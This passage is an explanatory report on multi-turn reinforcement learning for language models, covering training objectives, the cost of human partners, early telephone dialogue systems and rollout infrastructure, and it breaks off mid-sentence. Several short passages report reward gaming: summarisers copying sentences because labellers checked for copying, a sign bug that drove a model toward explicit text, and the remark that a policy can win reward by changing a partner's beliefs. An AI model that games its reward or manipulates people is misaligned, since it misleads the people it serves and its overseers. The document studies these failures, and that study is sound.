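# Multi-turn reinforcement learning of language models against humans or other models

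## What is multi-turn reinforcement learning, and how does it differ from tuning single responses?

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model on whole conversations. The model talks with a partner, which may be a person, a program that imitates a person, or another language model. It receives a numerical reward for how the conversation went, at the end and sometimes along the way, and training makes the kinds of conversation that received higher rewards more likely.

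Most of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant takes the conversation so far as fixed, has the model write one reply, and scores only that reply. This report calls it single-response preference tuning. It can favor different replies than multi-turn reinforcement learning does, because a good move in a conversation does not always look good at the time. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which is a poor message on its own but may be a sensible way to start haggling. Similarly, a clarifying question doesn't help until the other party answers it.

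### The standard pipeline

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In the rest of this report, "the policy" means the language model being trained.

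The standard way to tune single responses is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then collected competing responses to about 33,000 prompts, asked people which they preferred, and used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of a person. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

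Developers usually build the reward model out of the fine-tuned language model itself. As *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a software framework for this training, explains, they remove the final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, and have the network output a single number instead. To fit that number to people's choices they need a link between scores and preferences, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two responses with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), then the probability that a person prefers y is

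P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for those people, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough drifts into text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The last stage therefore maximises the score minus a penalty:

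E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts and responses, π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

In this set-up, an episode consists of one prompt, one response from the policy, and one score from the reward model. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the policy just wrote. Theorists call this kind of one-step problem a bandit, after the slot machine, because pulling the arm produces a payout but doesn't change the machine.

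### The conversation as a decision problem

A conversation lacks that property. What the model writes now changes what the partner writes next, which changes what the model can usefully do afterwards. The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process, and Lang and colleagues fit conversations to it as follows:

- The state, sₜ, is the conversation so far.
- The action, aₜ, is the policy's next turn, meaning its next complete message, which may run to hundreds of tokens.
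- The transition is the partner's reply. The new state, sₜ₊₁, is the old conversation with the policy's turn and the partner's reply added at the end. A partner may answer the same message in different ways, so the transition is a probability, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).
- The horizon, T, is the number of turns the policy takes.

One complete conversation produced in training, from the opening message to the reward, is a rollout. If rₜ is the reward that follows the policy's turn t, the aim is a policy that maximises the expected total,

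J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ],

where the average runs over opening requests, over the policy's own random choices and over the partner's replies. Often every reward but the last is zero, because only the finished conversation shows whether the user got what they came for. Set T to 1 and the problem turns back into single-response tuning.

Lang and colleagues mostly don't use a numerical reward. In their main formulation, a judge (a person or a model) compares two finished conversations, and the goal is a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of such comparisons. The states, turns and replies are the same as above.

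Turns are easy to confuse with tokens because RLHF software treats writing one response as a long series of small steps. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody replies between one token and the next, so the token-by-token problem involves no interaction, however long the response. Distinguishing tokens from turns also reconciles two claims about the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Lambert, who counts each token as a step, reports that RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1, which leaves later rewards at full value. Knox and colleagues count each turn of the conversation as a step, and they criticize the same kind of system for in effect setting γ to 0, so that rewards from later turns count for nothing.

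### The update

The algorithms that popularised RLHF belong to the policy-gradient family. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the chapter of his textbook on these methods, reduces them to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Δθ is the change to them. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make turn aₜ more likely in conversation sₜ. The number Ψₜ measures how well the turn worked out. The update makes the turn more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

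Single-response tuning and multi-turn training differ in what goes into Ψₜ. In single-response tuning it comes from the reward model's score for that one reply. In multi-turn training it comes from the return, the sum of the rewards from turn t to the end of the conversation:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Most algorithms then subtract V(sₜ), the policy's expected return from the same point. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than the average. Without the subtraction, training with only positive rewards would push the policy towards every turn it took, including bad ones, though by different amounts.

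The probability of a whole conversation is the probability of the opening message multiplied, at each turn, by the probability that the policy writes what it wrote and the probability that the partner replies as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on the weights, so the partner's terms drop out of the gradient. Developers can therefore train against a partner without modeling how it chooses its replies. Unlike single-response tuning, which needs no replies, this training does need the partner's replies to the messages the policy has just written, because a stored conversation records how somebody answered a different message.

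### Long chats in the training data are not enough

Developers can train a model on long conversations and still optimize each reply separately. ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and the assistant that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2022 all hold extended dialogues. But on Knox and colleagues' reading of the published methods, the developers tuned these systems as though each reply ended the conversation, and nobody had explained why.

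*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes how developers collect data by having annotators read a conversation history and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn. Suppose the history contains ten exchanges and the assistant misread the request in the third. The policy being trained is trained only on the eleventh reply. It may become good at apologising and recovering, but the third reply is part of the state, and quite possibly a different model wrote it.

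Splitting the same chat into eleven separate training items does not solve this problem. Each reply then gets its own score, but the third reply is scored only on how good it looked at the time, so the confusion it caused over the next eight exchanges is not counted.

### A request with two readings

A hypothetical example shows how the two objectives differ. A user sends a request that has two possible meanings. Of the people who write those words, 60% mean the first and 40% mean the second. If the policy assumes the first meaning and answers immediately, its expected reward is 0.6, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

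The policy can also ask which reading the user has in mind. A rater who sees only that turn gives it 0.3 because it doesn't answer the request. But if the conversation continues, the user replies and the policy then succeeds 95% of the time. After a deduction of 0.1 for the user's trouble, asking is worth 0.85.

| First turn | Score from a rater who sees only that turn | Expected value of the whole conversation |
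|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |

Single-response tuning teaches the model to guess, because the rater scores guessing at 0.6 and asking at 0.3. If the whole conversation is optimised instead, the model learns to ask, since asking is then worth 0.85 and guessing 0.6. The update formula gives the same result for a policy that currently guesses half the time and asks half the time. Under the rater's scores, the policy's average is 0.45, so asking has an advantage of −0.15 and becomes less common with each update. Under the conversation values, the average is 0.725, so asking has an advantage of +0.125 and becomes more common.

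Tuning on conversations favours a question only when asking is worth more than guessing. If 90% of users meant the first reading, guessing would be worth 0.9, and a policy tuned on conversations would guess too. With these numbers, guessing becomes the better choice above 85%. If the user is impatient and the extra exchange subtracts 0.4, guessing is better even in the 60–40 case, where it is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.55.

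### Who can supply the long-run value?

The example doesn't strictly require a multi-turn algorithm. If the rater had thought through what would happen next and given the question a score of 0.85, ordinary single-response tuning would have taught the model to ask.

Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this. A turn's optimal advantage is the total reward expected from making that turn and playing perfectly afterward, minus the total expected from playing perfectly throughout. The best turn always scores 0 and any worse turn scores below 0. In the example, asking scores 0 and guessing scores −0.25. If these advantages are used as the per-turn rewards, no conversation can total more than zero, and a policy that always takes the top-scoring turn gets exactly zero. Choosing greedily, one turn at a time, is therefore optimal over the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor.

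So the dispute is about who can supply that number. Knox and colleagues think people may be supplying it already. They imagine two partial routes through a simple task, each of which has lost two points so far. One is optimal, and the other has led to a worse position. The two are tied on points, but they expect most people to prefer the optimal one. In earlier work they found that a model in which people judge by departures from optimal play fits recorded human preferences better than one in which people add up rewards. If people who rate chat replies judge this way, reward models have been estimating long-run value all along, and bandit-style tuning is less short-sighted than it looks.

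That condition may well not hold. The experiments in the 2023 paper used small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences, and its section on chat models reinterprets existing methods without testing whether raters can foresee the rest of a conversation. There is reason to doubt that they can when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. Lang and colleagues argue that a rater can hardly choose between an answer and a question without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot then does. Zhang and colleagues, including Knox, speculate that raters lean towards complete but presumptuous answers and that assistants ask too few questions as a result.

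To fix this, Zhang and colleagues changed how responses were labelled but kept a one-step algorithm. They used short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, that several human annotators had answered. For each distinct answer, they created a simulated user who wanted that answer. A language model played these users and replied to the assistant's clarifying question, and the assistant then gave its final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer was preferred. Zhang and colleagues then trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

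A Llama 2 model that could choose between answering and asking went from asking on 12% of questions to asking on 56%. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the desired ones, rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that always ask. Ranking these models' candidate questions by outcome gave F1 scores of 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on three base models, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when ranking them with a reward model trained on single-turn preferences. This is decent evidence that outcomes carry information that single-turn scores lack. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because simulated users did both the labelling and the testing, and the comparison with the reward model tested which question to ask, not whether raters penalize asking.

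A score fixed in advance can also become wrong, because a question's value depends on how the policy uses the reply. Suppose the policy in the invented example asked, ignored the answer and chose the more common reading anyway. It would succeed 60% of the time and lose 0.1 for the delay, so its average score would be 0.5, below the 0.6 for guessing immediately. The right score for the same message changes as the policy improves, so a rating from last month applies to an older policy. Continuing the conversation to its end with the current policy measures the value directly, but it requires a human or another model to reply.

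### Lambert's 2023 complaint, and the choice of partner

In his essay *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, which the annual review of his newsletter Interconnects dates to October 25, 2023 (Interconnects, 2023), Lambert argued that RLHF does not explore in any meaningful way. It treats each response as a single action, so there is no sequence of actions and no need for long-term credit assignment, or working out which turns deserve credit or blame for the final reward. He thought training over multi-turn conversations would change this, but said it was "not done at all" because of the infrastructure. Throughput, the amount of training a system completes in a given time, falls almost to zero when people have to reply during training. Conversations between language models avoid the wait for people but are hard to synchronise, and Lambert credited only Anthropic with doing that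 at the highest level.

Lambert gives no measurements for either obstacle, and his essay rests partly on what he was hearing from companies. His phrase "not done at all" is too strong if taken literally, since Lang and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning for dialogue going back to 2016. But as a description of how companies tuned their large assistants, it fits what Knox and colleagues found in the published methods that same month. Lambert's textbook still describes single-step episodes as the common form of RLHF and multi-turn training as a possible extension.

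Lambert expected that the partner in such training would more likely be another language model than a person. Developers can choose among three kinds:

- A person, whose reactions are the ones that finally matter and who is slow to give them.
- A user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the human side of the conversation. It answers quickly, and it resembles a person only as far as its makers have managed.
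- Another model in a role of its own, such as an opponent or a negotiating counterpart. When this model is a copy or an earlier version of the policy, the arrangement is self-play.

Nearly all of this setup also applies to agents that use tools. In Lang and colleagues' formulation, the state is the user's original query plus a summary of the results so far, the action is a call to a piece of software or a message to the user, and the software's output replaces the partner's reply. The objective and the update formula stay the same.

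A person in a conversation has aims, limited patience and beliefs that can change, and a user simulator imitates these traits. A tool-using agent has no such partner. A compiler, for example, has none of these traits and returns the same error for the same code. A policy in conversation can therefore earn its reward by finding out what the partner wants and providing it, or by changing what the partner believes.

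## Why does training slow so much when people must reply inside the loop?

In this kind of training, a person can be a rater, who reads and scores finished text, or a partner, who answers the policy's messages. Standard RLHF takes little of a rater's time because the reward model does most of the scoring. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used 60,000 human judgements to train a model that summarises articles. The model made 2 million attempts during training, about 33 for each human judgement.

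People can't reply to a message until the policy has written it, and after each update the policy writes different messages that need new replies. If a conversation needs six human replies, someone has to write them one after another, and a thousand such conversations need six thousand replies.

### How long the machines wait

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each update uses 512 conversations with six human replies in each. Each reply takes 75 seconds to think of and type, so a conversation takes 7.5 minutes of human time. If 50 people work at once, they finish 500 conversations in ten rounds and need an eleventh for the last 12. The machines therefore wait 11 × 7.5 = 82.5 minutes per update.

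In general, an update with N conversations, P people, k replies per conversation, h minutes per reply and m minutes of machine time takes

⌈N / P⌉ · k · h + m

minutes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the machines need 5 minutes of their own, the update takes 87.5 minutes and they are busy for about 6% of it. Five hundred updates take 30 days, a little over four weeks, and 32,000 hours of human conversation.

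Five minutes a step is realistic for a small model. *CAFE* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter search agent, without people, for 500 reinforcement-learning steps in about two days on eight graphics processors, or just under six minutes a step. Allowing 75 seconds for a person's reply may be slow for light chat. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study in which people talked with language models, stopped the clock and sent participants a reminder when they had gone more than a minute without writing. But a person who has to read several hundred words before answering could easily need longer than 75 seconds.

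Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change | Wait for people, per update | Share of time machines are busy | Length of 500 updates | Hours of human conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 min | 6% | 30.4 days | 32,000 |
| Machines twice as fast | 82.5 min | 3% | 29.5 days | 32,000 |
| 100 people | 45 min | 10% | 17.4 days | 32,000 |
| 512 people | 7.5 min | 40% | 4.3 days | 32,000 |
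| 30-second replies | 33 min | 13% | 13.2 days | 12,800 |

Faster machines save less than a day. Hiring more people shortens the run a great deal, until there is one person per conversation. Adding people after that doesn't help, because the six replies in a conversation have to come one after another, which still takes 7.5 minutes. Hiring also doesn't reduce the total human work, which falls only with shorter replies, fewer replies or fewer conversations.

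Wages are a smaller obstacle than the delay. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text annotation, paid workers $12 an hour, the rate recommended by the recruitment platform Prolific. At that rate, 32,000 hours cost $384,000 before the platform's fees. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* puts the price of a smaller contract for ordinary preference data at about $500,000, so companies already spend similar amounts on human judgements.

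But $384,000 covers only one run. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes RLHF as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings, so developers have to try several, and each trial with live partners needs new conversations. The run also takes four weeks only if 50 people are at their keyboards day and night. With one eight-hour shift a day, it takes three months. Developers also can't easily call people in whenever the machines are ready. Lambert reports that data companies schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead.

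### OpenAI's experience with live raters

Ziegler and colleagues had trouble with people in the loop even though those people only rated text. A reward model fitted to the original model's summaries may misjudge the different summaries that the policy writes later, so in their online runs, people rated the current policy's output throughout training.

The run paused whenever labels fell behind a schedule, which required three quarters of the labels collected during the run to arrive by its midpoint. To make pauses less likely, the software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company, Scale AI. The reward model was refitted from scratch 19 times during the run.

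OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had produced the text. That delay was tolerable because the existing reward model could keep scoring text in the meantime. In a conversation, however, the model must wait for each human reply before it can continue. If each reply took 30 minutes, a conversation with six of them would take three hours.

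The researchers complained more about the system's fragility than about the delay. Labelling, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran at the same time, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole system. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the fault. Quality control was also harder, because by the time the checks had identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had ended.

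The finished summarisers copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% in their summaries of news articles, straight from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that this happened because some labellers simply checked for copying, a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate. They say they failed to catch the problem because online data collection had made quality control harder.

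Having people in the loop also didn't prevent a worse failure in another run, when a coding error reversed both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished. OpenAI suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run.

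There is fairly good evidence that live ratings improved summaries, but it comes from very few runs. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online model to the offline one 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. For news articles, the figure in the table is 65%. On a simpler task, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two methods did about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that an advantage for online training on an automatic score may be largely noise, since training runs vary and repeating them with people is expensive.

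### Collecting in batches

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a large batch of judgements on the current policy's output, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy against it, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy. People can take days over a batch, which leaves time to check their work, and the developers can repair one component without running the others. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) formalises the same scheme and gives another reason for it, which is that updating a language model after every judgement takes too much computation.

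Anthropic used a version of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks and giving each new policy to crowdworkers. A crowdworker typed a request, chose the better of two possible replies, and continued the conversation from that reply. The five weeks produced 22,000 comparisons. A conversation typically included about four, which implies some 5,500 conversations.

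Crowdworkers preferred the models trained this way to models trained only on the earlier data. Bai and colleagues also ran comparisons that held the amount of data fixed, to separate the effect of fresher data from that of more data. They caution that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, which complicates the comparison.

Crowdworkers also had to wait for the assistant. One version usually drafted 16 replies and used a reward model to choose among them. Crowdworkers told Anthropic that conversations with this version went more slowly, and Anthropic raised their pay.

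Batching has since become ordinary practice. Lambert describes contracts under which a data company delivers preference judgements every week for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He notes that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection.

One drawback of this compromise is that, between batches, the policy trains against a reward model that wasn't trained on the policy's latest responses. *RLHF Deciphered* explains that the reward model learned from an earlier model's mostly mediocre responses, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses get better. Bai and colleagues similarly found that their reward models were worse at picking the better of two responses when both scored highly.

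The larger problem is that batching provides a substitute for the rater between collections but not for the conversation partner. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote follow-up messages, but they were replying to the previous week's policy. Training can therefore score what the current policy writes, but not how the conversation would have continued.

A developer could instead collect many whole conversations before training on them. If the invented run collected its 256,000 conversations in five batches, the machines would stop for people five times instead of 500, and they could do other work while waiting. But each batch would have to supply 100 updates, so by the last update the policy would be learning from conversations held by a version 99 updates older, a gap called staleness. The 50 people would still have to talk for 640 hours each.

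Lambert traces a further difficulty to a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. People who write a request may favour replies that flatter them, so it could be better for somebody else to judge the replies. In a conversation, the judge would have to be available at every turn, since the first person can't continue until the judge has chosen a reply. Lambert concludes that collecting multi-turn data isn't really practical with a separate judge.

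### People cannot be reset

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, runs the same task several times, compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, and makes the turns in the better rollouts more likely. *CAFE* and *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) both use groups of eight. In the second paper, the policy converses with a language model that plays a teacher, and the software can restore that model to exactly its starting state after each conversation.

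A person who takes part in several rollouts of the same task remembers the earlier ones. They explain the problem better the second time, or more curtly, and by the eighth time they are probably bored. Later rollouts therefore start under different conditions from the first, and a comparison between them partly reflects the order in which they happened.

Giving the eight rollouts to eight different people avoids that, but differences between the people then add noise to the scores. In the earlier example of a request with two readings, asking scored an average of 0.85 and guessing 0.6. Suppose that scores for single conversations vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, because people differ in how patient they are and how clearly they describe what they want. If the model asks one person and guesses with another, the guess scores higher more than a third of the time.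 It takes about 32 people for each opening before the true gap of 0.25 is twice its standard error.

Multi-turn learning doesn't strictly need repeated attempts, because the policy-gradient update still points in the right direction on average when every conversation has a different partner. But the update is noisier, and reducing the noise takes more conversations, which are in short supply when the partners are human.

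### Telephone systems that learned from their callers

Even so, some early dialogue systems learned from live callers. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. NJFun had to identify the activity, location and time of day a caller wanted, despite imperfect speech recognition.

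The designers fixed most of NJFun's behaviour by hand and left it to choose only whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm what it had heard or move on. They summarised each call's history in seven features, such as how confident the speech recogniser was and how often NJFun had already asked. That gave 62 possible states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions.

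During training NJFun chose at random. The designers had worded the options so that any sequence of them would make sense to a caller. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 calls, and the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. From these counts they computed the value of every choice:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is their estimated probability, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The reward was 1 if NJFun ended by searching for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The 42 choices can be combined in 2⁴² ways, over four trillion, but the researchers didn't have to test each combination, because every call that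 passed through a state added to what they knew about that state, whatever had happened earlier in the call.

The learned policy opened with the broad question, narrowed it when it had to ask again, and confirmed mostly when the recogniser's confidence was low. With 21 new callers, it completed 64% of calls correctly, compared with 52% for random choices. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the difference on a measure that gave credit for partly correct searches was significant. Callers' opinions of the service didn't improve.

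NJFun never had to wait for people between updates because it calculated its policy once, from a single batch of data. In 2011, *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, described a telephone guide to places to eat and drink in Cambridge that instead updated its policy after every call. Over 24 days, 252 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, completed 2,960 rated calls. After 680 calls, the system did about as well as one trained with simulated users.

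This policy was also small, choosing among eleven actions based on four numbers describing the call. Standard algorithms would still have needed on the order of 100,000 calls. Gašić and colleagues needed far fewer because they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar values, so the system could learn from each call about situations it hadn't met. The method also measures the uncertainty of each estimate, and the system tried an action more often when it could plausibly be the best.

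*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, a follow-up by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, moved to 129 features and 16 actions. A policy trained on about 1,000 live calls succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated calls and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. Training with real callers was worth the effort here, at least compared with that simulator. Using ten times as many simulated calls didn't help and may have made the policy worse.

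These studies also recorded how people change. Each NJFun caller attempted up to six tasks. The learned policy raised completion from 46% to 69% on the last four. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy had adapted to practised callers. But the tasks came in a fixed order, so differences between the tasks may explain the result instead.

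In the Cambridge trial of 2011, callers' ratings became less reliable as the system improved. When the policy acted at random, callers reported success in 26% of failed calls. That rose to 57% during live learning and 68% with the simulator-trained policy, presumably because failures are harder to notice when the system behaves sensibly. The follow-up study therefore learned only from calls where the rating agreed with an automatic check, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls.

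Little of this carries over directly to a language model. NJFun could learn by counting because calls kept returning to the same 62 states, and its opening choice came up 311 times. The full text of a conversation hardly ever repeats, and a language model can reply with any message. The telephone policies also needed so little computation that they could be updated after each call. At the 2011 trial's pace of about 123 calls a day, the 256,000 conversations of the hypothetical run would take more than five and a half years.

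### Paid partners for language models

Unlike those systems, a pretrained language model already understands most of what people say to it, so it may need far fewer than 256,000 conversations to learn a narrow task. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with paid human partners from Mechanical Turk. The person and the model both saw ten abstract shapes. The person described three to five of them, often over several messages, and the model had to select exactly those.

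Chen and colleagues ran six rounds of about 330 games and retrained the model after each round. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. Even at this size, the high cost of crowdsourcing limited the experiment. They compared six variants of their method for three rounds and continued only the best one for another three.

The model played with people live but was trained between rounds. Instead of asking people for ratings, a copy of the original model read each game afterwards and judged from the person's next messages whether they had reacted well to each selection. The variant that went the full six rounds was trained only to imitate the selections that had drawn a positive reaction. Chen and colleagues say they had too little data to fit a reward function and so couldn't do online reinforcement learning. Their result shows that a couple of thousand human conversations can teach a language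 model a lot when the task is narrow and the person's next message reveals whether the last move was right. It gives much less reason to expect the same when a message's benefit appears only several turns later.

An earlier project, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), needed many more conversations for a task that also sounds simple. It started from 55,000 episodes in which people asked an agent to build a tower in a particular way. The researchers annotated the episodes, fitted a reward model, trained the agent against it and had people interact with the new agent. They went through this cycle twice and left open how best to alternate training with human interaction.

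More recent work has mostly kept people outside the loop. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of past conversations between users and an assistant, so nobody had to reply during training. It leaves for future work a deployed model that keeps updating as its users talk to it.

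## Why are conversations between models hard to synchronise, and what has been done about it?

If another language model takes the person's place, replies arrive within seconds and at any hour, but the conversations in a batch still advance at different speeds. A model can't write a message until the previous one is finished, and a conversation can't be used for training until it has ended and been scored, so expensive processors sit idle for much of that time.

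### One training step

A training cluster runs two kinds of program. The inference engine writes text quickly, and the trainer computes the weight updates. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Miles v0.1*, describe software that links the two. With a second model as the partner, one training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The trainer copies the policy's latest weights to the inference servers.
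2. A server reads the opening message and writes the policy's first turn.
3. The software passes that turn to the partner and waits for the reply.
4. A server reads the reply and writes the policy's next turn. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the conversation ends.
5. A program, a reward model or a judge scores the finished conversation.
6. The trainer recomputes the probability of every token the policy wrote and adjusts the weights.
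7. The trainer sends out the new weights, and the next batch begins.

Even the last step takes noticeable time for a large model. In tests with GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, broadcasting the whole model to 16 machines took 58 seconds. Having many machines each send only the parts that a recipient needed reduced this to 8.5 seconds, but on a single machine that method was up to 70% slower than broadcasting.

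Steps 2 to 4 take most of the time. They involve prefill, in which the engine processes many tokens of new text at once, and decoding, in which it generates text one token at a time. Every message from the partner requires another prefill before the policy can continue.

### The key-value cache

To choose the next token, a language model compares its current position with every earlier token. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Both depend only on that token and the text before it, so later messages don't change them. Inference engines therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

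Suppose a conversation gains 1,000 tokens before each of its eight turns. Without a cache, the engine reads 1,000 tokens before the first turn, 2,000 before the second and so on, for a total of 36,000. With a cache, it reads 8,000.

The engine can avoid this work only if the next turn goes to the server that holds the cache. Miles sends all turns of a conversation to the same server, and starts each new conversation on the server with the fewest active requests. In a large run with tool-using agents, this produced a cache hit rate of 96%.

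The cache takes up more memory with every turn. A hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes apiece, needs 147 kilobytes of cache per token, or 4.4 gigabytes for a conversation of 30,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, so a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes has room for 14 such conversations. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes single requests whose caches grow to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the engine has to suspend some conversations and often has to process them again from the start.

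A growing cache also slows down writing, because for every token the GPU reads the model's weights and the cache of each active conversation from memory. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists a memory speed of 3,350 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's H800. At that speed, the hypothetical model could write at most 164 tokens per second for a single conversation of 30,000 tokens. With 14 such conversations, it could write about 600 tokens per second in total, because the GPU reads the weights once for all of them, but each conversation would receive only 43.

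A GPU running many conversations at once produces more text in total, but one running only a few finishes each conversation sooner. Li and colleagues therefore send short conversations to machines that run many at once, and long ones to machines that run only a few. On clusters with several types of processor, this raised total text generation speed by up to 48% and cut the time it took 95% of rollouts to finish by up to 64%, compared with the strongest alternative they tested.

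### What a second model adds

Two different models can't share a cache, because keys and values depend on the weights. Even two copies of the same model usually need separate caches, because each side tends to have private instructions at the start of its context, and these change the keys and values of everything that follows.

If the partner in the example is another 8-billion-parameter model, each conversation needs 8.8 gigabytes of cache. Putting both models on every GPU leaves 48 gigabytes for caches, enough for five conversations. Giving each model its own GPU leaves enough for 14 conversations across two GPUs, or seven per GPU. Self-play with identical weights also fits seven per GPU, since one copy of the weights can generate both sides.

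Running the two models on separate GPUs uses memory better but makes the GPUs harder to keep busy. If the partner takes 20 seconds per turn and the policy takes 10, two thirds of the conversations are with the partner at any moment. The policy's machines need enough other conversations to fill the gap, and the caches of the waiting conversations still occupy memory. Developers can move those caches to slower memory, or delete and recompute them, but both take time. The best division of machines between the models also changes if one model starts to write longer messages during training.

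*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with similar conflicts between a model in training and a different model serving customers on the same GPUs. The two models' caches had incompatible layouts, and engines that reserve a fixed block of memory for each model need tens of seconds to resize the blocks. A long prefill for one model could also delay the other's output. These models didn't talk to each other, but two conversing models on shared GPUs would compete for memory and computing time in the same way.

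### Waiting for the slowest conversation

A straggler is an unusually slow rollout that holds up the rest of its batch. Suppose a batch has 256 conversations of eight turns each. The time each turn takes, including the partner's reply, is independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, so many turns are short and a few are long. The average conversation then takes 80 seconds.

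Suppose first that the software waits for all 256 conversations after every turn. While k conversations are still busy, the next one finishes after 10/k seconds on average. The whole round therefore takes

10 × (1/256 + 1/255 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 61 seconds,

and eight rounds take about 490 seconds.

Now suppose that each conversation continues at its own pace and the software waits only at the end. A conversation is unfinished after t seconds if fewer than eight turns have ended, which has the probability

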